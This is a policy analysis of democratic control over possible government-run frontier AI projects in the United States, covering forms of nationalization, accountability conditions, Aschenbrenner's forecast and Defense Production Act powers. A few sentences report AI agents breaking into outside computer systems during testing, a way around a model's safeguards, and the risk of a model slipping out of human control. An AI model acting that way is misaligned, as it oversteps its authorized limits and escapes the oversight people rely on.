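# Democratic Control of Government-Run AI Projects and the Role of Regulatory Capacity Built in Advance

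## What a state-led AI project is and what democratic control of it means

A state-led AI project is an effort to develop the most advanced artificial intelligence in which a government sets the goals and makes the final decisions, whoever owns the laboratories. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build the strongest systems, and the federal government buys from them and tests some of their models. Several writers expect this arrangement to end, and some want it to. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. Such a programme would raise the old constitutional problem of how legislatures, courts and voters can control something that the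 executive runs quickly and probably in secret.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Which systems qualify changes as the field advances, so the term is hard to define in law. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of SB 1047, a vetoed 2024 California bill that would have covered only models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, then among the best reasoning models, after apparently spending less than six million dollars on the final training run of R1's base model. Winter and Bullock would therefore let a regulatory agency write and update the definition, though they acknowledge that people generally regard agencies as less accountable to the public than legislatures.

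Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, but definitions differ. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, defines it as AI that is at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. *AGI and Democracy* (Lazar and Pascal, 2023) requires that a system be able to perform any cognitive function that humans now perform, at the level of the median person or better. A system could meet the first definition but not the second, so a statute that put AGI under public control would have to choose between them. Winter and Bullock mostly write of "transformative AI" instead, meaning AI that brings on a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition avoids the disagreement over tasks, but nobody can apply it with confidence until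 the transition has begun.

### Who owns, who pays and who decides

In total nationalization, the state takes full ownership and control of private AI developers. In soft nationalization, it gains control through contracts, orders, licences, equity stakes or security rules without taking full ownership. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can hide the more precise question of who has custody of a system, who may release it and who has the final say over its use. Its main example is from 2026, when the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, because of a reported way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic remained privately owned throughout. To lead an AI project, however, a government must be able to choose what gets built as well as forbid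 its release.

In a public-private partnership, the state and companies agree on how to divide costs and decisions. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* recommends the American COVID-19 vaccine programme as a model. A centralized project merges or displaces all other frontier development in the country, regardless of who owns it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) stresses this distinction, because a government can be deeply involved through defence contracts and partnerships while several projects continue. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how a government could centralize development without nationalizing any company, by gaining control of the computing power needed for frontier training so that nobody outside its own project can train a frontier model. Whether existing US law would permit this is disputed.

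| Form | Who owns the laboratories | Who pays | Who decides | Other frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-private partnership | Companies, sometimes with shared facilities | State and companies | Both, as their agreement provides | Usually continue |
| Soft nationalization | Companies, perhaps with a state stake | Companies, the state or both | The state, as far as its contracts and orders reach | Continue, often under similar controls |
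| Total nationalization | The state | The state | The state | Continue, unless the state takes them too |
| State-led centralized project | The state, companies or both | Mostly the state | The state | Join it or stop |

The rows overlap. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between companies and a US-led group of allied governments that would bring frontier training runs together at one computing cluster, so it is both a partnership and a centralized project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds the possibility that a government sets up its own independent project without any takeover.

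If a government held 5% of an AI company in non-voting shares, the shares would give it no say in the company's decisions, and the company would be no closer to being a state-led project. A similar arrangement is under discussion. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had floated the idea of leading AI companies giving US sovereign funds 5% of their equity. A government can also influence a company without owning shares in it. In August 2025 President Trump called for the resignation of the chief executive of Intel, the chipmaker, and days later announced that the government would take about a tenth of the company, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Any pressure from that call came from his office, since the government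 did not yet have the shares.

When a state contract dictates what a laboratory trains, the state pays and chooses the goal, while the company keeps all its equity. This is soft nationalization, and the project is state-led within the scope of the contract, even if the company also sells chatbots. The supplier shares the final decision only if it can hold to limits on how its work is used; otherwise it is an ordinary contractor. Anthropic worked for US government and classified customers while excluding two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon disputed its right to exclude them, as the Cairo Review recounts.

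If a government merges an AI laboratory into a ministry, the state owns the laboratory, funds it and makes its decisions. This totally nationalizes the laboratory but does not centralize AI development. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, so the other four would still compete with the ministry.

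### Four conditions of democratic control

None of these forms is democratic or undemocratic in itself. A parliament may have firm control over a ministry and none over a contractor, or the reverse. A test of democratic control therefore has to look at the relationship between those who run the project and those who are supposed to check them. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

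Adapted to a state-led AI project, with one addition, this yields four conditions:

1. **Knowledge.** Elected bodies know that the project exists and what it is doing.
2. **Reasons.** They can demand explanations and question the answers.
3. **Consequences.** They can change the project, cut its funds, remove its leaders or stop it.
4. **Timing.** They can do all this before the project's results are irreversible.

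Courts and voters are also part of democratic control, but they depend on the same chain, because judges can't rule until someone brings a case and voters can't respond to something they haven't heard about.

Bovens insists that openness alone is not accountability, because publishing information does not ensure that any particular body will scrutinize it. His definition also requires that consequences be possible, though they need not actually follow. The forum need not impose them itself. An audit office usually cannot enforce its findings, but a parliament that reads them can put pressure on the minister.

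Democratic control also depends on timing. Bovens calls accountability retrospective by nature, but accepts that the prospect of it also shapes conduct beforehand. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also places it basically after the event. That is good enough for most public business. A bad road scheme wastes money, but the next parliament can cancel it. With advanced AI, governments may not get a second attempt. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that severe harm could begin during training or internal use, before any release, if a thief copied the model, its developers misused it, or it slipped out of human control. Lazar and Pascal think democracies should step in even earlier and decide whether to pursue AGI at all, and they cite human cloning as a technology that societies chose to hold back. Even someone who rejects their scepticism about AGI can accept that a vote should come before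 the decisive step, since a later vote would do little more than ratify it.

A legislature can have little control over a state-led AI project even when it seems to have plenty. Suppose a parliament passes an act that grants 40 billion over four years to a national AI programme. Members know what the money is for, but when they ask which systems the programme is training and for whom, the minister replies that the answer is secret. The act pays out the whole sum in advance and gives parliament no power to halt the work or dismiss the director. The intelligence services start to rely on the finished system after eighteen months, but the first full report is not due until the fourth year. Parliament had real power only when it voted on the act, which was when it knew least about the programme. It now knows a little, but it cannot get reasons for the programme's decisions, impose consequences,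 or act in time.

Real proposals can have the same gaps. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposed federal framework for private developers. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US office that tests frontier models, would evaluate every such model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The government could therefore find a problem without being able to stop the release, and an understaffed office might not find it in time.

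### Control by whom, and benefit for whom

Democratic control of a state-led project requires a forum outside the executive, even when the president is elected, because the executive is the actor in Bovens's sense and an actor cannot serve as its own forum. The US government's growing portfolio of shareholdings illustrates the difference between executive and democratic control. CBS News, citing a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, reports stakes in 41 companies by about the end of 2026. Cato analyst Tad DeHaven says that the administration acquired them without congressional approval, whereas Congress authorized the 2008 bank rescues, in which the state also took shares.

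The same distinction shows a weakness in Winter and Bullock's answer to the worry that regulators might abuse new powers. They rely on Congress and the White House to oversee agencies. Both are reasonable checks on an agency that regulates companies, but if the White House itself runs the project, only Congress remains of the two.

Public benefit is different from democratic control. Altman suggested a government-run fund that would let the American public share in AI's financial growth, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Such a fund could pay citizens a dividend every year without giving them any say in what the companies build. A legislature in full control of a project, meanwhile, may use it foolishly or unjustly. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes that, if the two companies fail in the financial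 markets, they should become national laboratories that are under democratic control and serve the public interest. Public ownership doesn't guarantee either democratic control or public benefit, so the four conditions would have to be written into the founding statute.

Consultation also falls short of democratic control. Lazar and Pascal observe that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control", because whoever invites the inputs has already set the agenda. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* holds that an allied project would face fewer doubts about its legitimacy if several democratically accountable governments formed it. That may be right, but a joint body can become less accountable to all of the parliaments behind it. Bovens wrote his article because of a long-standing concern of this kind about the European Union.

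### The argument for building capacity early

Regulatory capacity is the information, expert staff, legal authority and secure procedures that let a public body govern a technology competently. Winter, who directs the law and AI research organization LawAI, and Bullock, a senior research fellow there, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend almost without limit on regulatory capacity. Their essay rests on four stated assumptions: that transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, that its capabilities and risks are profoundly uncertain, that a technology of such military importance will inevitably need some government oversight, and that the institutions for that oversight take years to build.

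The case about state-led projects is one strand of the essay, and Winter and Bullock do not set it out step by step. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. A state-led AI project is likely enough to matter.
2. An improvised one would probably escape democratic control.
3. Regulatory capacity takes years to build.
4. Capacity built early makes such a project less likely, or more accountable if it comes.

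If all four hold, governments that care about democratic control should start building now.

Winter and Bullock explicitly assert premise 3. They support it by saying that recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and designing lawful powers are slow, but they give no figures. They also assert half of premise 4, writing that unprepared institutions raise the risk of "extremely undemocratic outcomes". Their example is the crash programme that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicts. They reason that a government with other good options is less likely to be driven to such a programme.

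The remaining steps are largely implicit. On premise 1, they commit only to "some degree of government oversight", which is far weaker than a government-run project, and they distance themselves from Aschenbrenner's certainty and his dates. Their general case for capacity does not need this premise, since they recommend preparing for many possible futures, but the case from democratic control does. They describe premise 2 more than they argue for it. They compare the improvised project to a student's all-nighter before an exam and call the outcome undemocratic, but they do not explain how haste would shut out a legislature. On the second half of premise 4, they say that a prepared government would get better outcomes from such a project, but a project can be safer or more competent without answering to anyone outside the executive.

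Premise 4 also leaves unspecified whose capacity should grow. CAISI is part of the executive branch, so giving it more staff and better information would keep the president better informed. Congress would benefit only to the extent that CAISI had to report to it.

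## Whether a government-run project is likely

The argument from democratic control depends on a state-led AI project being likely enough to matter. Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction of one in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, where he writes that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". He means this mainly as a forecast. He also thinks such a project is the least bad option, but he would expect one even if it were not.

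### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with military power. He expects superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, to arrive soon after AGI, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He expects that the entire US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. Superintelligence would also have civilian uses, but so does nuclear technology, and the US government ran the atomic bomb project itself rather than leaving it to a private company.

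Aschenbrenner then argues that AI companies cannot keep such a system secure. A spy who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, would have the system itself, and an American lead would disappear at once. A laboratory would need extreme vetting of staff, constant monitoring, rooms built for classified work and guards at its data centres to keep out a determined foreign intelligence service. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could manage this alone, and he thinks security is almost reason enough for a government project. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) reports that he expected key breakthroughs to leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

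Aschenbrenner thinks rivalry with China will make a government project urgent. He assumes that Beijing will start a formidable AGI effort of its own, and that the United States will want to pool Western researchers and chips to stay ahead. The United States may also want to use part of its lead for safety, for example by delaying a training run for three months when the test results look ambiguous. Competing companies would struggle to do that, because any company that waited would fall behind the others. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation changes every week. He also objects to leaving the decisions to chief executives, since democracies long ago decided that elected governments should command the military.

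Aschenbrenner's prediction could come true even if officials see none of this early. He compares the situation to early 2020, when almost nobody in office took COVID-19 seriously, yet within weeks Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. He expects a similar turn in Washington around 2026 or 2027. By then, he thinks, leading scientists will agree that AGI is close, and something will have frightened the government, perhaps an AI system that helps a novice make a biological weapon, one that hacks critical systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a laboratory. In his scenario, the leading laboratories then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress pays for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

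Aschenbrenner's prediction is broader than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. He says the project need not involve literal nationalization. The laboratories might have the same relationship with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or they might form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. These arrangements range from soft nationalization to a centralized project, and a large enough defence contract could count as "some form" of government project. A merger of the laboratories or the move to a secure site would be much easier to distinguish from ordinary business.

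Aschenbrenner's reasoning also has a gap, because most of his premises support heavy state involvement but not necessarily a state-led project. Intelligence agencies could help guard private data centres, a licence could forbid a dangerous training run, and a statute could stop a chief executive from controlling certain military uses. Only the aim of pooling researchers and chips plainly calls for a single project. Aschenbrenner would answer that separate rules can't keep up with an emergency, and that somebody must be able to make hard decisions quickly on poor evidence. This is a serious reply, but he admits he isn't confident that a government project would do this competently, so his argument depends on the private alternative being worse.

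### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a proposal similar to Aschenbrenner's. In the first of its 32 recommendations, it asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by MeriTalk. The Commission defined AGI as systems that would equal or exceed human capabilities in all cognitive domains and outdo the sharpest human minds at every task.

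The proposed Manhattan Project-style programme would use conventional means. Leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who brought the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in early 2025 that the project would have to work through contracts, as he said the atomic and Apollo programmes had. He added that the Commission had largely left the details to the executive branch. The contracts would determine who chooses the training goals and who can stop the work, and therefore whether the programme was a subsidy, a partnership or soft nationalization. The Commission asked Congress to fund the programme without specifying which of these it would be.

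Kuiken argued for urgency on the grounds that Americans should expect China to surprise them and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that it had moved ahead. That may be prudent advice about research, but it is an awkward argument for a crash programme because, by its logic, a lack of evidence that China is racing to AGI supports the programme about as much as evidence that it is.

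A year later, the proposal was no longer the Commission's leading recommendation. The Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) made 28 recommendations and singled out ten as the most important. The first asked for a new body to enforce export controls and sanctions. Another would let Chinese customers rent access to advanced chips through the cloud but not buy them. The Commission still favoured national technology drives and called for a "Quantum First" goal for 2030. None of the top ten recommendations that were published proposed an AGI programme. However, the second, on technological competition with China, appears only in a classified annex, so the public cannot rule out that it concerned one.

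The Commission's 2026 report came out on 18 November. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes its main AI proposals as security assessments for sensitive uses of Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights are published so that anyone can run them), and a duty on chip exporters to show that sales to China do not displace American needs. The summary mentions no AGI programme. The page for the *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) shows that Kuiken was the Commission's vice chair by then, so the change did not happen because he left.

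*Two Loops*, a Commission research paper from March 2026, suggests one reason why interest may have moved. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in its list of key concepts, but its argument is about Chinese manufacturers. They deploy open models, the models generate industrial data, and the data improve later systems, with less and less need for the most advanced chips. If China's advantage comes mainly from wide use of AI, a rapid American push to build AGI would not directly counter it.

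### Control by degrees

Someone could accept nearly everything Aschenbrenner says about national security and still expect the government to add controls one at a time, as problems arise, rather than create a single project. The government might begin by requiring laboratories to report large training runs and serious incidents. After a security breach, it could station officials inside the laboratories, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at power plants. It could then restrict who may buy access, require approval before the largest training runs, or insist on a say in senior appointments. On this view, full ownership would come last, if ever, because each earlier step would address part of the problem that might have justified ownership.

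This path avoids several problems with a government takeover. Google's AI laboratory shares data centres, staff and products with the rest of the company, so a government that wanted only the laboratory would first have to separate it. Owners worth trillions of dollars would resist in court and in Congress. Officials who believe that private competition produced the American lead would worry about losing that lead if the competition ended.

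Investment in AI has also changed the comparison with the 1940s. In his essays *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected this investment to grow enormously. According to a scorecard of the same title published two years later, it has exceeded even his projections. He takes this growth as a sign of how important the technology will become, but it also means companies are already paying for much of what he expected Congress to buy. A ministry would find it hard to match their spending, and harder still to recruit their researchers on government salaries.

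This objection is strong against a state laboratory built from scratch but much weaker against control by contract, because a contractor's researchers keep their employer, pay and shares. The government needs only enough influence to decide what they work on, which it might get by being an indispensable customer or by controlling permission to train AI models. Private wealth therefore makes total nationalization less likely but does little to prevent a state-led project.

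A government may not need even that much influence if it can buy what it wants. The armed forces use many things they neither design nor own. Buying works as long as companies sell on acceptable terms, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that they may not. Buying also doesn't help officials who worry about what a company might build, or have stolen, before it has anything to sell.

The two forecasts are similar, since Aschenbrenner would count a network of defence contractors as the government project he predicts, but they differ on speed and consolidation. He expects a shock that makes separate controls look far too slow and brings the laboratories together within a year or two. The gradual forecast assumes that officials will respond to each shock with the next available tool. The gradual path also has a drawback for democratic control, because a series of orders, contracts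 and conditions may give the government the final say over AI development without any one vote on whether it should have that power. With a crash programme, the government would at least have to ask Congress for money.

### Ownership as a matter of principle

Some opponents reject state control in any form. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats full ownership as "hard" nationalization and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships as "soft". This report uses "soft nationalization" more narrowly, only for arrangements that give the government control. Thierer mainly argues that nobody knows in advance which designs or uses of AI will prove valuable, and that rival firms in a market find out by trying them. A government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which firms and methods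 to support, and it would decide by politics instead of experiment. He also fears for free speech, because AI systems handle information. For the problems that others want to solve through ownership, he prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

Thierer's argument is about what governments should do, but it is also evidence that nationalization would meet opposition on the American right. That opposition has limits, since a Republican administration has been buying shares in private companies. Thierer also notes that proposals for state ownership or control now come from progressives, populist conservatives, national security hawks and AI companies. But these groups want different things. A security hawk who wants secrecy and speed, for example, would have little reason to support a fund that pays dividends to citizens.

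On the left, the case for nationalization rests more on ownership and power than on China. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the government own half of the large AI companies. Schneier and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would go as far as full ownership, but only of companies that fail in the markets. If AI does a large share of the economy's work, the owners of a few companies could collect income that now goes to wages, and a tax on profits would leave them in charge of the systems. Schools, hospitals and courts might come to depend on products whose makers answer to investors. A public owner could give a laboratory a different purpose and keep useful but unprofitable services running. There is also a straightforward argument that taxpayers should share in the results where they have already supplied research, computing power or guaranteed demand.

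Thierer prefers taxes, which can redistribute money, and general rules, which can forbid particular harms, but neither decides what a laboratory should build. Public ownership gives that decision to whoever runs the government, so a progressive who wants a future administration to have that power must also be willing to give it to the present one. With exactly half the votes, the state could block the other shareholders but not outvote them. To direct the work, it would need one more vote or a special right in the company's charter.

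Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, tries to separate the public's share of the profits from political control. A fund outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI would hold small stakes in AI companies, with capped voting rights or none. It would avoid board seats or give them to independent trustees, and the companies would still be subject to competition law, liability and safety rules. Kalash worries that a state with money in an AI company may regulate it less strictly, and that companies may offer shares for that reason. A 5% stake could then make a government takeover less likely by giving the state a financial reason to leave a profitable company alone.

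Kalash thinks seizure is unlikely in most democracies but says nationalization has already begun, because he counts subsidies, procurement and export controls among its early stages. By that standard, most advanced industries would count as partly nationalized. Most of the measures he lists also do not let the state choose what a laboratory trains.

### Events to December 2026

Aschenbrenner's window runs to the end of 2028, so it is too early to call his prediction false. By about mid-2026, the two-year scorecard marked a formal US project as "open" because the security agencies were more involved but no project existed. Events in the following months are a better test of his mechanism, because several resemble the shocks he expected to trigger it.

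In September 2026 AI companies disclosed that their agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into outside computer systems during testing, including government websites. A researcher drew wide attention by resigning from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction, and the company's chief executive called for slower development. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes what Washington did next. President Trump, who had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" earlier in the month, signed a voluntary accord with company leaders, while Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two safety bills through the Senate. The government therefore reacted to a demonstration of autonomous hacking at about the time Aschenbrenner had predicted, but its response was to obtain promises from the companies. One could reply that no disaster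 had occurred and that the warning was milder than the one he had in mind.

An espionage scandal followed in October, when the New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former data centre executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), Huang resigned on 12 November. Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring him back, but reinstated him within days, after Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the directors. Members of both parties in Congress called for tighter export controls and new investigations. Nvidia makes chips and is not a frontier laboratory, so this is an imperfect parallel to spies inside OpenAI. Still, politicians responded to the suspected infiltration by fighting over exports and oversight, and Trump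 used his influence to get Huang reinstated, not to take over the company.

The evidence on Chinese progress gives Aschenbrenner's argument only partial support. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that much of that progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. This fits his warning that American advances would leak, but extraction can work through a model's ordinary outputs, without theft of the weights. Moving researchers into a secure building would not stop it, though checks on customers might. The two-year scorecard puts the best open Chinese models only three to six months behind the leading proprietary ones and credits them with genuine innovations in design. A gap that narrow could frighten the US government into starting a project, but it also weakens the case for one, because secrecy protects a lead only against rivals who cannot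 make the same discoveries themselves.

Of the three American initiatives that sound like a government AGI project, the Genesis Mission comes closest to being one. Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers and scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and build AI agents that help with research. The government is developing AI for goals it chooses, but the purpose is to speed up science in fields such as energy and materials, not to build the most capable general-purpose system, and private frontier development continues alongside it. The mission is therefore not a state-led AI project as defined here, though it could become one if a later order gave the department enough computing power and told it to train a frontier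 model.

Buying shares in OpenAI would make the government a part-owner but would not by itself set any research goal. By June 2026, Thierer was citing press reports that senior officials had held preliminary discussions with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. A purchase on the scale Altman reportedly suggested would amount to soft nationalization only if it came with special rights, such as a veto over training plans or the power to appoint executives.

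The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, will consult and plan but builds nothing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, will lead it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's job includes drawing up "plans for responding to SI-enabled [super intelligence-enabled] threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. The Force's report is due after 120 days, in about February 2027.

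The Justice Department set up its own task force on 13 October and made it public on 5 November. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, its job is to coordinate investigations and lawsuits, recommend enforcement priorities and act as the department's contact with Clayton's Force. The founding memorandum also asks it to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". These instructions show a department preparing to police a private industry and protect it from foreign misuse, rather than to absorb it.

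Clayton's appointment supports one part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, that national security officials would take the lead. If the administration later wanted a development project, an intelligence chief with ties to every frontier laboratory would be an obvious person to organize it. The February report will be more informative than the Force's name. It would be evidence for a project if it proposed joint secure computing sites or government-directed training, and evidence against one if it proposed testing and incident response.

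The November elections make the large versions harder to achieve. Democrats won majorities in both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Trump needs their votes for the vast appropriations in Aschenbrenner's scenario. Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override his veto, so a statute such as Bernie Sanders's would need Trump's signature to become law before 2029. In a real emergency both sides might agree quickly, as they did over COVID-19. Without one, the most likely measures are those the executive can take alone. The plans that members of Congress discussed in November concerned incident reports, audits and export controls, all of which would leave AI development to private companies.

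### China, Europe, India and the Gulf

Washington has no clear foreign AGI project to copy. The Chinese state has more power over companies than any democratic government does, and the House Homeland Security Committee calls the spread of Chinese open-weight models a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. This is soft nationalization to the extent that officials can tell developers what to build, but several companies develop competing models, so it is not a centralized project. Publishing the weights would also be a strange choice for a government running a secret race. The committee was warning Americans about these models, so it had no reason to play down the state's role. A hidden programme could still exist alongside the public ones.

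Elsewhere, governments mostly pay for the resources that AI development needs. Kalash describes European Union funding for large computing centres, which count as partnerships as long as the companies and researchers who use them choose their own goals. India's national AI programme gives domestic developers money and computing power, and reports suggest that the state may take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI. The Gulf states invest through sovereign wealth funds. If a ruler controls such a fund and the fund controls a developer outright, the state can both own the developer and direct its work far more easily than the US government could. But a company some way behind the frontier would still not be a state-led project in the sense used here.

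### How likely each form is

Public forecasts provide little basis for estimating probabilities. Aschenbrenner gives dates but no probability, and his wording leaves it unclear what would count as fulfilling the forecast. Kalash's "unlikely in most democracies" has no deadline. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but this measures concern rather than support for public ownership. The likelihoods below are therefore judgements, and they cover the United States to the end of 2028.

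Public-private partnerships such as the Genesis Mission already exist and will almost certainly multiply, because the government has good reason to seek more. In most of them, the government and companies will share costs and access, but the government will not have the final decision over a frontier model. A minority government stake in a leading laboratory is also quite possible, since both the administration and OpenAI have reportedly shown interest.

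Soft nationalization is the most likely route to a state-led project. Partial versions, in which the government can delay a release or restrict customers, are more likely than not, and the temporary restriction on Fable 5 was an early case. A version in which officials also choose what the main laboratories train is less likely than not by 2028, but it could emerge from a series of security measures without the government buying any companies. That possibility is enough reason to take the premise seriously.

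Total nationalization of the leading developers is very unlikely. It would be expensive and slow, face determined opponents in both parties, and give security officials little they could not get by other means. A government rescue of one bankrupt laboratory is more plausible, especially if the armed forces depended on its models.

A centralized project by 2028 currently looks unlikely, because the US government has responded to its first serious AI scares with coordination and voluntary promises. Proof that China had stolen a frontier model, a war over Taiwan or a lethal attack by an AI system could change that estimate within weeks, and Aschenbrenner is right that governments sometimes do in a month what they had ruled out for years. A project begun after such a shock would start in the conditions least favourable to legislative control, with the plans unfinished and the executive pressing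 for speed.

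## What a government could do without new legislation

The US president could gain considerable control over AI companies under existing statutes. He could require a company to fill government orders first, demand information about its models, restrict its exports, classify the work it does for the government and exclude it from federal contracts. He would almost certainly need a new statute to take over a laboratory against its owners' will, and a large new project would need money that only Congress can appropriate.

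### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles that remain. Title I covers priority contracts and the allocation of resources, Title III covers financial support for industry, and Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to gather information.

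Under Title I, the president can require a company to accept a contract that he considers necessary for national defence and to fill it before its other orders. An agency does this by putting a priority rating on the order. The supplier must then meet the government's delivery date, even if that delays commercial orders, and it passes the rating on to its own suppliers. Agencies issue millions of these orders, according to the law firm Baker Donelson. The president does not have to notify Congress first or get its consent. Anyone who wilfully disobeys risks a fine of up to 10,000 dollars and a year in prison, although a company can challenge the order in court.

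A priority order works best for something a company already sells, such as chips or access to an existing model. The regulations let a supplier reject an order for an item it does not supply, so a laboratory could argue that the government cannot order it to train a new model or to retrain an existing one without its safeguards. The Act also excludes employment contracts, so the government could not use it to stop researchers from resigning.

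The power to gather information lets the executive demand records from companies, by subpoena if necessary. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report any plan to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They also had to disclose the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, though Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the order did not specify which tests to run. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but he or a later president could restore the reporting duty without a vote. The Act generally bars publication of confidential business information, so voters would not learn what companies report to the executive.

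Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) allows loans, loan guarantees and purchase commitments. The president must usually notify the banking committees of both chambers in writing, and must wait 30 days if support for one shortage would exceed 50 million dollars, but he can waive these steps in a national emergency. On 22 October 2026 Trump issued a memorandum invoking the DPA for oil production and refining, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. He could issue a similar memorandum for AI just as quickly, but it would have little effect without money. The billion dollars of DPA energy funding that the newspaper mentions came from a 2025 statute.

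Most of these powers expire unless Congress renews them. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to 30 January 2026 and again to 30 September. A continuing resolution, a stopgap funding law, moved the date to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the resolution passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and that Trump signed it on 2 September.

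The Act's expiry date gives Congress unusual leverage. A majority in either chamber could demand conditions for renewal, because a president cannot veto a refusal to renew his powers as he could a bill limiting them. When Congress extended the Act in September, it changed only the date, although the secretary of war had threatened six months earlier to use the Act against Anthropic. Letting the Act lapse would also harm the armed forces, which rely on it for ordinary supplies.

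### Allocating computing power

Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. This power might allow the government to stop rival training runs without buying any shares.

The president would first determine that advanced computing power was scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government could not get enough of it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. The Commerce Department would then order cloud companies to set aside their largest clusters of AI chips for the government's project, and order chipmakers to send new chips there. A laboratory that rented one of those clusters would lose it and could not recover its losses from the cloud provider, because the Act protects companies from damages when they break a contract to comply with an order. The laboratory would keep its owners, staff and existing models, and could still sell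 access to those models from smaller data centres, but it could not train a successor.

Hastings-Woodhouse says a literal reading of the Act appears to permit this, but that others dispute whether it would be feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. There are good reasons for doubt. Modern governments have rarely used the allocation power, and a recent use was modest. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, the Supreme Court has wanted clear authorization from Congress before the executive makes decisions of vast economic importance, and Congress has never clearly authorized the president to decide who may train an AI model. An order would also look weaker if its real purpose were to stop competitors and the government left the chips idle.

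Money is another obstacle. A government that reserves a cluster by contract has to pay for it, and the largest clusters are extremely expensive. If the government only forbids the owner to use the cluster, the owner can claim compensation.

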